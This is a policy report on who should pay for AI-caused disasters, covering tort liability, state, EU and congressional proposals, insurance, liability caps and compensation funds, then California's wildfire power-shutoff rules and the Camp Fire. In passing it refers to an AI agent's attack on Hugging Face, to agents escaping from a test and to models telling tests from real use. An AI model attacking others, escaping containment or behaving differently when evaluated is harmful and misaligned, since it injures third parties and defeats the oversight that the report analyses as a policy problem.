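Ball thinks tort liability could badly slow innovation in software, which has largely been free of it so far. He does not expect this to last, because judges could impose strict liability on AI developers without legislation. He therefore suggests two compromises, both of which would protect developers from lawsuits if they meet a safety standard. In the first, a regulator would write the standard. In the second, the industry or a standards body would write it, and a company could choose not to follow it and risk being sued.

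His more original idea is to have AI systems acting for a developer and its business customer quickly negotiate a contract that sets who pays for what. A florist might get more generous terms than a hospital. In return, the developer would be protected from tort claims. Customers would know in advance what they could recover, whereas in lawsuits a few plaintiffs win large sums and many get nothing.

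This could work well between the two parties to the contract. But the factory worker in the earlier example never agreed to one, and neither did Hugging Face. Ball says the contracts could include money for such third parties, but neither negotiating party has much reason to be generous to people outside the negotiation. A legislature would have to set the minimum, and in doing so it would still be deciding the liability rule.

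Ball does not claim that contracts would cover catastrophes, but he thinks liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent them, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme risks. PG&E's record before 2017 fits this view quite well. California's experience gives less support to his regulatory compromise, since the state certified all three large utilities for 2020 despite serious deficiencies in their safety plans.

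### Regulation first, with tort law assisting

Van der Merwe and his co-authors would choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one. Lawsuits can take years or decades, and most end in settlements that create no precedent. A company cannot pay damages that exceed its assets. Victims often cannot trace a harm to a particular model, and some harms, such as election interference, do not give any one person a good claim.

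Van der Merwe and colleagues see a role for tort law even after a regulator exists. A court can judge a new technology case by case while the regulator's rules are out of date, and companies may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. A company that fears lawsuits also has a reason to do more than the rules require. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore advise legislatures to be careful about protecting companies from lawsuits just because the companies followed the rules.

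Ramakrishnan reaches a similar conclusion through a more troubling argument. Society depends on AI developers to discover the dangers of their models, but a developer that investigates a danger creates evidence that victims can use against it. Liability may therefore discourage the research most needed for safety. This should be a bigger problem under negligence than under strict liability, where what the developer knew matters much less. Weil's punitive damages could bring the problem back under strict liability.

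PG&E and Edison resisted reporting the fires their equipment started, which fits this worry, though they may simply have wanted to avoid the expense. The CPUC eventually made the utilities report the data, and researchers now depend on it.

California's experience is weak support for putting regulation first, because its regulators asked little of PG&E before 2017 and Joseph's experts thought liability had mattered more than penalties. Regulation and liability seem to work better together. Regulation can produce the information courts need, and the threat of large damages gives companies a reason to take the regulator's rules seriously.

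### State and European law

California and New York were the first states to pass laws on frontier AI, and Illinois has since followed. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. Employees who report dangers can sue if the company retaliates, but the law gives people harmed by a model no new right to sue.

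New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on state enforcement. AI Frontiers described an earlier version with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor and the legislature agreed to lower those maximums to $1 million and $3 million.

These penalties are small next to a $10 billion disaster. But the laws may help victims indirectly, because their lawyers can compare a developer's published plan with what it did. If the developer broke a promise the law required it to make, that could be strong evidence of carelessness in a negligence case.

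A 2025 Rhode Island bill would have gone much further. It would have made developers liable to people who were not using the model if the model did something that would count as negligence or intentional wrongdoing by a human. Developers could have been liable even if they had been very careful. Such a rule would fit the Hugging Face attack well, since a person who did the same thing would have committed a crime.

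The European Union has moved closer to strict liability, but only for some victims. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive. The proposal would have kept fault as the basis of liability and made fault easier to prove, for example by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence. A revised product liability directive remains, and member states must apply it to products put on the market after December 9, 2026.

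The revised directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to prove a defect but not carelessness, and a court can presume the defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. However, only individuals can claim, and mainly for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. A company such as Hugging Face would have to rely on national law.

### Proposals in Congress

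Federal bills on AI liability predate the Hugging Face attack. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, would settle one of the questions above by classifying AI systems as products (Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Under the act, developers could be liable for defective designs and failure to warn, among other things (Leake & Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*). Another Senate draft, which the law firm Barnes & Thornburg analyzed, would help both Hugging Face and the trucking company by covering financial harm as well as injury and property damage.

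The attack gave the subject new urgency in the fall of 2026:

- In September, senators discussed a "duty of care" for AI developers. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).
- At the end of September, Hawley announced a bill to make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, as described in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). It would also apply criminal penalties for hacking to AI companies. He introduced it with Democrat Chris Murphy, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.
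- On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a broader framework for catastrophic AI risks the same day, as noted in Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

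Hawley's proposal may be weaker than it sounds because it requires recklessness, which is harder to prove than negligence. A developer that skipped the $50 million of testing in the earlier example would probably not be found reckless. The bill would help victims if it added to their existing claims, for example by covering financial losses, but it could hurt them if it replaced those claims. At the Senate hearing, Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability instead.

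The Senate's duty-of-care draft carries a similar risk. It would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Tort law is mostly state law. If the final wording also overrode ordinary negligence claims, victims could lose more than they gained, because a federal duty that only the commerce secretary can enforce would not compensate them.

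None of these proposals had become law by early December. President Trump has urged restraint in regulating AI. On September 29 he announced that AI executives had signed safety commitments, which he called "morally binding". Democrats, who won both chambers of Congress in November and take over in January, are preparing bills on AI testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). The bills would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

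## Insurance, liability caps and compensation funds for AI disasters

Whatever liability rule Congress or the courts choose, a developer can pay victims only from its assets and insurance. A company that could not pay the full damages a court might order is called "judgment-proof". It has too little reason to prevent the largest disasters, because other people would bear part of the losses.

### A worthwhile precaution that the developer skips

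Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets, and its model has a 1% chance this year of causing a disaster that costs $100 billion. Precautions costing $400 million would cut that chance to 0.5% and reduce the expected harm to the public by $500 million (0.5% of $100 billion), so they are worth taking. But the developer cannot lose more than its $20 billion, so its own expected loss falls by only $100 million. If it considers only its own costs, it will not take the precautions, even if it is strictly liable for the whole disaster.

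Insurance can change this if the premium depends on how careful the developer is. Suppose the developer buys $60 billion of coverage for losses beyond its own $20 billion. If the premium equals the insurer's expected payout, the insurer would charge $600 million without the precautions and $300 million with them. The developer would save $300 million in premiums and $100 million in its own expected losses, which is just enough to pay for the precautions.

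| Loss covered by the developer's assets and insurance | Developer's gain from the precautions | Worth $400 million? |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion (assets only) | $100 million | No |
| $40 billion | $200 million | No |
| $80 billion | $400 million | Breaks even |
| $100 billion | $500 million | Yes |

If the insurer cannot tell whether the developer has taken the precautions, the premium will be the same either way, and the developer will again gain only $100 million by taking them. If the policy also covers the developer's own $20 billion, the developer will gain nothing. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the damage. Badly priced insurance can therefore make a developer less careful than it would be without insurance.

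It would also be hard to buy $60 billion of coverage. Insurers seem willing to cover at most about $20 billion for a single company, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). With that much insurance, the developer in the example would gain $200 million from the precautions, half of what they cost.

Cristian Trout, who has written several papers on insuring AI, does not think insolvency is the main problem. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so they could pay for this disaster and would have reason to prevent it. He worries more that developers are racing for market share, that competitors benefit from each other's safety research without paying for it, and that founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. PG&E's history suggests that insolvency is not the only problem, since the company had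 plenty to lose before 2017 and still neglected cheap precautions.

### Ways to make up the difference

Most proposals try to put more money behind the developer's promise to pay:

- The government could require developers to carry insurance, as most states do for drivers.
- Developers could form a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that its customers own. They would in effect insure each other.
- Insurance companies could share the risk in a pool, which regulators might force them to join.
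- The government could cover losses above what private insurers can bear. The United States did this for terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when insurers lost $32.5 billion and many stopped offering coverage.

Gabriel Weil proposes adding punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have gone much worse, which would make a developer pay for part of the catastrophe before it happens. Suppose the model in the example also has a 5% chance of causing a $1 billion accident of this kind, and the precautions would halve that chance too. If a court would add $16 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the developer would gain $525 million by taking the precautions, so it would take them.

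However, $16 billion is 16 times the compensation, which is above the U.S. Supreme Court's usual limit. Paying that much would also leave the developer with only $3 billion, so it would have even less to lose from the next disaster. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, a report from Oxford University, recommends larger punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure, along with compulsory insurance for some uses of AI. Combining them seems sensible because neither measure covers the whole range of losses.

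### What insurers cover in 2026

Many business insurance policies predate generative AI and do not mention it. Insurers have generally had to treat AI accidents like any others, partly because courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favor.

Insurers are now adding AI exclusions to their policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for much of the U.S. industry, introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI. It removes coverage for injury, property damage and some other claims from a business's general liability policy, according to the law firm Fenwick. Another law firm, Jones Day (2026), describes a broader exclusion that the insurer Berkley calls "absolute".

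More than 60 insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. The paper cites an April report that regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests from large insurers.

Insurers with permission to exclude AI might not do so. AIG said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. In July, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that it might take time to learn how widely insurers were using the exclusions, since customers would see them only when they renewed. By November, the exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies, according to Lucas's *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (2026).

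These changes mostly affect businesses that use AI, but developers also have trouble getting enough coverage. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks. In the example above, that much insurance would raise the developer's gain from the precautions by just $1.5 million. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. The company also disclosed that its insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Some specialist insurers sell AI coverage, but their limits are about $25 million to $50 million per customer.

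Insurers have good reasons to be cautious about covering AI. They have little data on how often it causes losses or how large they are, and they cannot easily check how a customer uses it. A flaw in one popular model could also cause losses at thousands of businesses on the same day. House fires in different cities, by contrast, are mostly independent, so an insurer can predict roughly how many it will pay for each year.

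Even without the new exclusions, ordinary policies would be little help in the worst disasters. Trout expects nearly all of them to exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure such as the power grid. They also limit the payout for a single claim.

The attack on Hugging Face raised the question of whether insurance policies that cover the actions of a "user" also cover those of an AI agent. CSIS warns that some may not, if by "user" they mean an employee or contractor. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to strengthen the wider AI community's defenses, but CSIS reported in September that OpenAI had not agreed.

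### The nuclear precedent

Insurers were similarly reluctant to cover nuclear power in the 1950s. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made the industry insurable by capping plant operators' liability. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) explains that the act set the cap at the maximum insurance available to the industry. The federal government backed the private coverage. Congress has renewed the act repeatedly, most recently until 2065.

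Europe also combines private and public money. The Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear liability, provides for at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member countries together, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026).

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar system for frontier AI. It would apply to events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers would be strictly liable for these events and would have to carry insurance for them. Their liability would also be:

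- Limited, with a cap well above what the developer could pay from its own assets.
- Exclusive, so victims could claim only from the developer and not from, say, the business that was using the model.

Exclusive liability is meant to make insurance cheaper. If victims could sue the developer, its cloud provider and its customers, insurers for all of them would have to set money aside for the same disaster. Trout also argues that the developer is usually in the best position to prevent the harm, especially as AI systems act more independently. But a customer who used a model recklessly might owe the victims nothing. A law could let the developer recover money from such a customer, though this would bring back some of the litigation.

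The system must also clearly define which events it covers. Trout suggests using the size of the loss, the type of technical failure or the kind of target. A definition based only on losses would have missed the Hugging Face attack, which did limited damage, but one that included agents escaping from a test could have covered it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident", and with billions of dollars at stake these could take years to resolve.

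The best argument for the nuclear system is that insurers monitored plant safety once they had money at risk. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. A separate mutual insurer requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry regulates itself. When one utility did not act on the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and two of the utility's top executives lost their jobs.

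Nuclear insurers also seem to have estimated the danger better than the government. In the 1970s they expected about one serious incident every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report estimated one every 20,000. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, says the insurers were much closer and gives insurers some of the credit for a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents at U.S. plants. It is hard to say how much they deserve, since the plants also had a strict federal regulator.

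CSIS points out that the United States has only about 100 commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, and that an accident at one causes a local loss. AI models run inside a great many businesses. This difference is a strong objection to copying the nuclear system for everyday AI errors, but it matters less for Trout's proposal, which would cover a few developers and only the most serious events.

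A more serious problem for Trout's proposal is that a reactor stays much the same for decades, while developers replace their models several times a year. Trout replies that insurers can test an AI model cheaply, which they could never do with a meltdown. But models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a good result may be weak evidence of how a model will behave later.

### When insurance makes companies safer

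Insurers do not always make their customers more careful. Trout's 2025 paper compares cases in which they did with cases in which they failed, and finds that insurers are most likely to reduce harm under certain conditions:

- The insurer could lose a lot of money on a single customer. Industry insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones.
- The insurer specializes in one industry, and preferably belongs to the companies it insures.
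- It has little competition. Otherwise it might pay for safety research or train a customer, only for a rival to win that customer with a lower price.
- The liability rule is clear and strict. Under negligence, an insurer can save money by helping its customer hide evidence of carelessness.

The last condition comes partly from cyber insurance. After some attacks, insurers' lawyers kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company because the findings might have helped people suing it. The company then learned less about how to prevent another attack.

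Trout concludes that a law requiring many AI companies to carry small policies would achieve little, because insurers would compete on price, wait for losses and exclude catastrophes. He would require only the few frontier developers to carry coverage, for named catastrophic risks and with limits of about $2 billion or more. His law would forbid insurers to exclude biological attacks or failures of critical infrastructure. It would also stop a developer from meeting the requirement with an insurance company it owns, since such a company would not be independent enough to restrain it.

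Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that insurers would charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of coverage, and that few would offer much more than $500 million. The government would therefore have to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, or threaten to make insurers create a pool. Trout prefers the mutual because its members would share the savings from fewer accidents. But a handful of competing developers would control it, and they might all prefer low premiums to strict inspections.

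A $2 billion policy would do almost nothing to solve the judgment-proof problem. In the earlier example, it would raise the developer's gain from the $400 million precautions from $100 million to only $110 million. Trout's proposal therefore depends mainly on the insurer's own efforts. The insurer might refuse coverage unless the developer took those precautions, but it would have little financial reason to do so, because they would reduce its expected payouts by only $10 million. It would have a much better reason to insist on cheap precautions that developers neglect, comparable to PG&E disabling its reclosers during fire season.

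Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more pessimistic. They found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage, set shallow security requirements and often reimbursed ransoms, which may have encouraged more attacks. Trout says cyber insurers have recently improved by scanning customers' systems continuously and requiring basic protections. He accepts that insurers find it harder to reduce losses from deliberate crime, because criminals change their methods. This is a serious limitation for AI, since two of the most discussed dangers are cyberattacks and biological attacks. Insurance seems more promising for accidents in which an AI system escapes its developer's control.

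Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in the market's growth, but he did most of this research before joining and the company did not pay for it. He does not expect the market to produce useful catastrophe coverage without government intervention.

### Legal protection for certified developers

Some lawmakers would protect developers from lawsuits if the developers meet certain conditions, an arrangement known as a safe harbor. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would give a developer immunity when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer makes a mistake while using its model. To qualify, the developer would have to publish technical information about the model, including its known weaknesses, a condition that would reward disclosure more than safety.

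California's SB 813, also from 2025, more closely resembled a safety certification. The state would have approved private organizations to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have had some protection against claims for injury and property damage. SB 813 stalled in the legislature, and Congress has not passed the RISE Act.

Kierans and colleagues also suggest offering developers a liability cap like Price-Anderson's to persuade them to accept federal safety certification. In September 2026 CSIS called for governments to license independent organizations to verify AI safety. It also suggested a federal program modeled on the SAFETY Act, a 2002 law that limits lawsuits over approved anti-terrorism products. Licensed verifiers could be useful even without legal protection, because they would give insurers information they now lack.

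Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, oppose broad safe harbors. They argue that nobody yet knows which precautions work best, so a protected developer would have little reason to do more than the rules require. They add that it would be historically unusual to grant protection in exchange for measures as light as transparency and outside verification. They also argue that this protection would undermine insurance, because a developer has no reason to insure against damages it would not owe.

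California's safety certification for utilities has a similar purpose. It can spare Edison from repaying the Wildfire Fund in full, but it does not reduce what a family in Altadena can claim. SB 813, by contrast, would have made it harder for victims to win lawsuits, without providing a fund to compensate them.

The utility approach is fairer to victims, who have no say in whether a regulator certifies the company. It also does less damage if the regulator is too lenient, as California's was in 2020. Private certifiers that competed for developers' business might be even more lenient. If a state wants to reward certified developers, it could charge them less for insurance or reduce what they must repay to a fund, without changing victims' claims.

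### Who would pay for an AI fund?

A compensation fund could pay victims when their combined losses exceeded a developer's assets and insurance. California can charge utility customers for half of its Wildfire Fund because they have no other supplier, but an AI developer that raised prices to pay for a fund would lose some of its customers.

This would be less of a problem if every developer had to contribute. If frontier developers together had $100 billion a year in revenue, a 2% levy would raise $2 billion a year, or $20 billion in a decade. Developers could pass much of the levy on to customers because their competitors would face the same cost. Customers could still switch to a foreign model or one they can download and run themselves, so the levy would have to be fairly low or cover those models too.

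The fund would also need time to grow, and would hold at most $4 billion if a disaster happened in its second year. The government could lend the rest, or developers could promise to contribute after a disaster. U.S. nuclear operators already do the latter. If the damage from an accident at one plant exceeds its insurance, the others must help pay. This gives each company a reason to watch its competitors' safety. An AI disaster, however, could cause customers and investors to abandon the whole industry just when developers had to pay. Taxpayers would then probably cover the shortfall, even if no one had planned for it.

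The main objection to such a fund is moral hazard. Trout considers national compensation funds the worst form of insurance in this respect. His example is the U.S. fund for oil spills, which collects a fixed tax per barrel. A careful oil company pays the same rate as a careless one, so the tax gives neither a reason to prevent spills. Trout thinks such funds make sense only alongside strict regulation.

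The same objection applies to liability caps. Trout replies that a company's assets already limit what it can pay, so a cap set well above them, with compulsory insurance, makes the company responsible for more than it would be otherwise. He also doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, though he thinks it might make them do less. Someone who considers frontier AI very dangerous might welcome that.

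A version of this reply also works for a fund, if the developer pays first. In the original example, if a fund paid only after the developer had lost its $20 billion, the developer would still gain $100 million from the precautions, and the victims would receive far more. But if the developer owed at most $4 billion, roughly Edison's limit for repaying the Wildfire Fund, its gain would fall to $20 million, and it would be less careful than if it faced bankruptcy.

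California accepted this drawback partly to keep down utilities' borrowing costs, which their customers pay. That reason is weaker for an AI developer with several competitors. An AI fund should therefore require the developer to repay as much as it can, and charge more for riskier activity. Nobody can yet measure that risk well, but contributions could rise with how widely a developer's models are used. This would make expanding more expensive, but it would not distinguish a careful developer from a careless one of the same size.

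## How utilities decide to cut power before a fire

California officially calls a preemptive power cut a Public Safety Power Shutoff. A shutoff can prevent a fire but can also hurt people who depend on electricity, and the state has spent more than a decade working out when a utility may use one.

### Who may cut power

SDG&E asked for permission in 2008, and the CPUC refused but then agreed in 2012. The CPUC now recognizes that state law already gives private electric companies the authority to switch off lines for public safety. What it controls is how they use that authority. Its staff collected the rules in the CPUC's *Staff's Unofficial Compendium of Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Guidelines and Rules* (2022). Under the 2012 decision, the CPUC could consider whether SDG&E had:

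- shown that the cut was necessary to protect the public;
- used other available measures first;
- reasonably believed there was an imminent and significant risk of strong winds toppling its lines onto very dry vegetation;
- tried to reduce the harm to customers, for example by warning them.

If a shutoff was reasonable, SDG&E could also qualify for the liability exemption in its tariff, the official terms on which it serves customers. The CPUC set no minimum wind speed for shutoffs. It rejected the position that SDG&E should never cut power in winds below 91 mph, because such a ban would be extremely dangerous.

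The CPUC added to these rules in four of the next nine years:

| Year | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 2018 | The 2012 rules apply to all private electric utilities. Damage from wind-blown vegetation also becomes a reason to cut power. |
| 2019 | A cut must be a last resort, and the utility must justify choosing it over other measures. Customers and emergency services must receive notices on a set timetable. |
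| 2020 | The utility must describe the factors behind each cut and explain any circuit that takes more than 24 hours to restore. |
| 2021 | The utility must estimate the harm from the outage and explain why the benefits were greater. It must try to announce a cancellation within two hours. |

The "last resort" standard is looser than it sounds, because the CPUC expects utilities to use their best judgment in each case and has declined to set fixed triggers. In 2021 the CPUC said it had never reviewed whether a utility's decision to cut power was reasonable, although it could do so at any time. There is a good case for flexibility, since wind and vegetation vary across the state and each utility knows its own lines best, but it also lets each utility set its own thresholds.

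### From the forecast to a list of lines

PG&E describes its method in a public guide, *Wildfire Safety Power Outages* (2023). It has since changed some of the thresholds, and the current ones appear in its *Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Event Report* (2026), which covers a fairly small power cut on May 17 and 18, 2026.

PG&E's meteorologists first noticed the danger on May 13, when forecasts showed gusty north winds arriving on May 17. PG&E opened its emergency center on the evening of May 14. It could also consult fire simulations from a company called Technosylva, which runs more than 100 million of them for PG&E every day, looking up to five days ahead.

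The first step is to check whether a fire could spread quickly. PG&E considers a cut only where the forecast meets all of these conditions:

| Condition | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Sustained wind speed | Above 19 mph |
| Relative humidity | Below 30% |
| Moisture in dead twigs ("10-hour" fuel) | Below 9% |
| Moisture in larger dead branches ("100-hour" fuel) | Below 12% |
| Satellite index of how green the vegetation is | Below 0.36 |
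| Modeled probability that a fire would become catastrophic | Above 0.20 |

A 19 mph wind is not especially strong, and PG&E does not cut power under these conditions alone. It also looks for at least one of three further dangers.

The main one is a high combined risk of a line starting a fire and the fire becoming catastrophic. PG&E calculates it in two steps:

chance of ignition = chance of an outage × chance that the outage starts a fire

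risk score = chance of ignition × chance that the fire becomes catastrophic

PG&E considers cutting power where the score is above 6. It scales the score, so 6 is not a probability. The outage estimates come from a machine learning model trained on about 650,000 outages, weather records, the age of the poles and the height of nearby trees.

The second danger is a fire that crews could not stop. PG&E may cut power even where a line is unlikely to fail if simulated fires have flames above 10 feet and spread faster than 0.375 mph. According to research PG&E cites, crews will probably fail to stop the front of a fire once flames exceed about 8 feet. This test is meant to account for rare events that are hard to forecast, such as a metallic balloon drifting into a line.

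The third is a known defect. Inspectors tag trees and equipment that need work, and the most urgent tree tags require action within 24 hours. PG&E tries to finish this work before the wind arrives. If it cannot, the open tag raises the line's risk score and may lead PG&E to cut power.

The danger must also cover a large enough area. PG&E divides its territory into small hexagons and requires more than 140 of them to meet the criteria, a total of about 38 square miles.

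### Comparing the fire with the outage

For each circuit, PG&E next compares the harm a fire might do with the harm from switching off the power. It uses Technosylva's simulations to estimate how many people and buildings would be in the fire's path. For the outage, it multiplies the number of customers by the expected duration, then estimates deaths per million customer-minutes without power from earlier shutoffs and disasters such as the 2003 blackout in New York City. It also adds financial costs and gives extra weight to customers with medical needs.

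The result is a ratio, and a value above one supports the cut. All 31 circuits passed in May 2026.

PG&E's ratio of wildfire harm to outage harm may make power cuts look better than they are. The inputs PG&E lists do not include the chance that the line would start a fire, so the ratio seems to compare a definite outage with a fire that might not happen. If a simulated fire would do $50 million of harm and the outage would do $1 million, the ratio is 50. But if the line has only a 1% chance of starting that fire, the expected harm from leaving it on is $500,000, and the ratio falls to 0.5.

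The omission matters more for circuits that PG&E selected only because a fire there would be hard to stop than for those it selected for their high risk score, which already includes the chance of ignition.

The simulations can also understate the harm from a fire, because they cover only eight hours and a large fire can burn for weeks. For this reason, PG&E's lead meteorologist may recommend cutting power to a circuit even if the ratio is below one.

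### Warning customers and making the decision

The CPUC's timetable requires utilities to send these notices whenever possible:

- **48 to 72 hours before the cut:** emergency services, water and communications companies, and some others.
- **24 to 48 hours before:** all affected customers.
- **1 to 4 hours before:** all affected customers again.
- **During the outage:** when the power goes off, just before it comes back, and once it is fully restored.

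PG&E makes extra attempts to reach people who depend on electricity for medical reasons. If they do not respond to its messages, the company tries again every hour and may send someone to the door, according to PG&E's *Your guide to Public Safety Power Shutoffs* (2025).

Early warnings are more useful to customers but less accurate. PG&E warned 7,440 customers in May 2026 and later told 2,802 of them that their power would stay on. It cut power to 4,583 customers, 24 of whom had received no warning.

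About 12 hours before a planned cut, PG&E's staff start relying on live weather station readings instead of forecasts. The lead meteorologist summarizes the situation for a company executive called the Officer-in-Charge, who makes the final decision. In this case the decision came at 5:40 a.m. on May 17. SDG&E described a similar arrangement in a report on its November 2018 cuts, with a designated Officer-in-Charge at its emergency center.

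The Officer-in-Charge does not need the CPUC's approval to cut power, and the CPUC reviews the decision only afterward. For high-voltage transmission lines, PG&E consults the organization that runs the state's grid about whether a cut would endanger the supply elsewhere. The rules also cover requests to delay a cut, but the utility remains responsible for deciding whether its customers lose power, and it would also have to pay for a fire.

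### Turning the power back on

When the wind drops, PG&E declares a weather "all clear" for part of a circuit. Because a branch may have fallen on a line during the outage, crews then inspect the lines from the ground and the air and repair any damage before restoring power. PG&E aims to finish within 24 hours of the all clear.

In May 2026, about 206 workers and nine helicopters inspected roughly 1,051 miles of line. Customers got their power back an average of about three hours after the all clear, and all had it within 24 hours.

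The crews found a broken insulator, a broken crossarm, a detached ground wire and a balloon caught on a line. PG&E included simulations of the fires that could have started at these four places. Such discoveries are some evidence that the cut was useful, but damaged equipment does not always spark, and a spark does not always start a fire. A cut also prevents anyone from finding out what would have happened with the power on, so it is difficult to count false positives, the days when a utility cut power although no fire would have started.

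### Making cuts smaller

A single circuit can run through both a dry canyon and a town that faces little danger. Sectionalizing switches let the utility cut power only to the canyon. PG&E has installed them near the edges of high fire-threat districts. In a May 2026 shutoff, they kept the power on for about 32,272 customers, seven times as many as lost it, and they are probably the main reason the shutoff was so small.

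Insulation on covered lines makes contact with a branch less dangerous. PG&E had installed stronger poles and covered lines on more than 1,400 miles of its system by November 2025. It still cuts power to these lines in some weather, but its outage model accounts for improvements that have worked, so a stronger line should reach the shutoff threshold only in worse weather.

Local backup power keeps some buildings running while their usual power lines are off. A microgrid, for example, can disconnect part of a town from the main grid and supply its hospital, fire station and shops from local generators. PG&E's *PSPS Pre-Season Report* (2025) reported 13 microgrids on the company's distribution system. None was useful in May 2026, when temporary generators kept the power on for only four customers. Backup power seems more valuable in large shutoffs that reach town centers.

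PG&E says that 1.9 million fewer customers lost power in preemptive cuts in 2024 than in 2019. It credits both these improvements and favorable weather, but the figure does not show how much each contributed.

Fast-trip settings leave a power line on until its protective devices detect a fault, then cut the current within a tenth of a second. PG&E tried them on 45% of its line miles in high-risk areas in 2021 and extended them to all of those areas in 2022, covering about 44,000 miles of line serving 1.8 million customers.

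PG&E uses fast-trip settings much more often than it cuts power in advance. It rates fire danger on a scale from R1 to R5-plus. Under its 2023 guide, it turns the settings on at R2 or above in the peak season. In winter and spring it generally waits for R3, unless the weather is unusually windy and dry.

With fast-trip settings, customers keep their power unless something touches the line, a large advantage over a preemptive cut. But the outages that do happen come without warning, and crews have to inspect the line before restoring power. The settings also act only after a fault has begun. Even the 82% reduction in ignitions that Warner and colleagues estimated may not be enough in a severe windstorm, when a single ignition can destroy a town.

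Since a cut is supposed to be a last resort, the utility must explain why these or other measures would not have been enough. In its two-sentence explanation for May 2026, PG&E said that measures such as extra tree work and disabling reclosers would not have reduced the risk sufficiently, but it gave no figures. PG&E's ignition model accounts for fast-trip settings, so the company may have considered those settings more carefully than this explanation suggests.

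### PG&E leaves its lines on before the Camp Fire

PG&E reported to the CPUC that it cut power preemptively on October 14, 2018. Less than four weeks later, it decided not to cut power in the area where the Camp Fire started.

On November 6, PG&E began warning about 70,000 customers of a possible power cut. It canceled the plan on November 8, when the Camp Fire was already burning. In a statement published by YubaNet (2018), the company said it had canceled because "weather conditions did not warrant this safety measure".

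PG&E later told the CPUC that winds had been decreasing by 1 p.m. that day and that it no longer expected them to reach its criteria. But the first report of the fire came at 6:33 a.m., according to KTVU's *PG&E tells CPUC winds in Butte Co. didn't warrant pre-fire power shutoff*. The afternoon weather may explain why PG&E canceled the planned shutoff, but not why the power was still on at dawn. A weather station near Paradise had recorded gusts of 52 mph hours before the first report, according to Greentech Media's *Why PG&E Didn’t Cut the Power to Possibly Prevent California’s Deadliest Wildfire*.

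Michael Wara, a Stanford scholar interviewed for Insurance Journal's *PG&E Decided Not to Cut Power as Winds Raged Before California Wildfire* (2018), argued that a utility should set its threshold for cutting power below the level at which the danger begins. This makes sense because forecasts can be wrong and wind varies from one canyon to the next, but a lower threshold also means more power cuts on days when no fire would have started.

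But a lower threshold for cutting power would not have prevented the Camp Fire. PG&E's plan focused on lines below 70 kilovolts, and the fire started on the 115-kilovolt Caribou-Palermo transmission line. PG&E was allowed to switch off such lines but had left them out of its plan, according to KQED's *Grid Managers* (2018). If PG&E had gone ahead with the planned cut, thousands of people would have lost power, but this line would have stayed on.

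The fire started when a worn metal hook on a nearly century-old tower snapped and the live cable it held swung against the steel, creating an arc. CPUC investigators blamed years of inadequate inspection, including a long-term failure to examine the tower up close, as reported in KQED's *State Probe Says PG&E Missed Deadly Flaw on Line* (2019).

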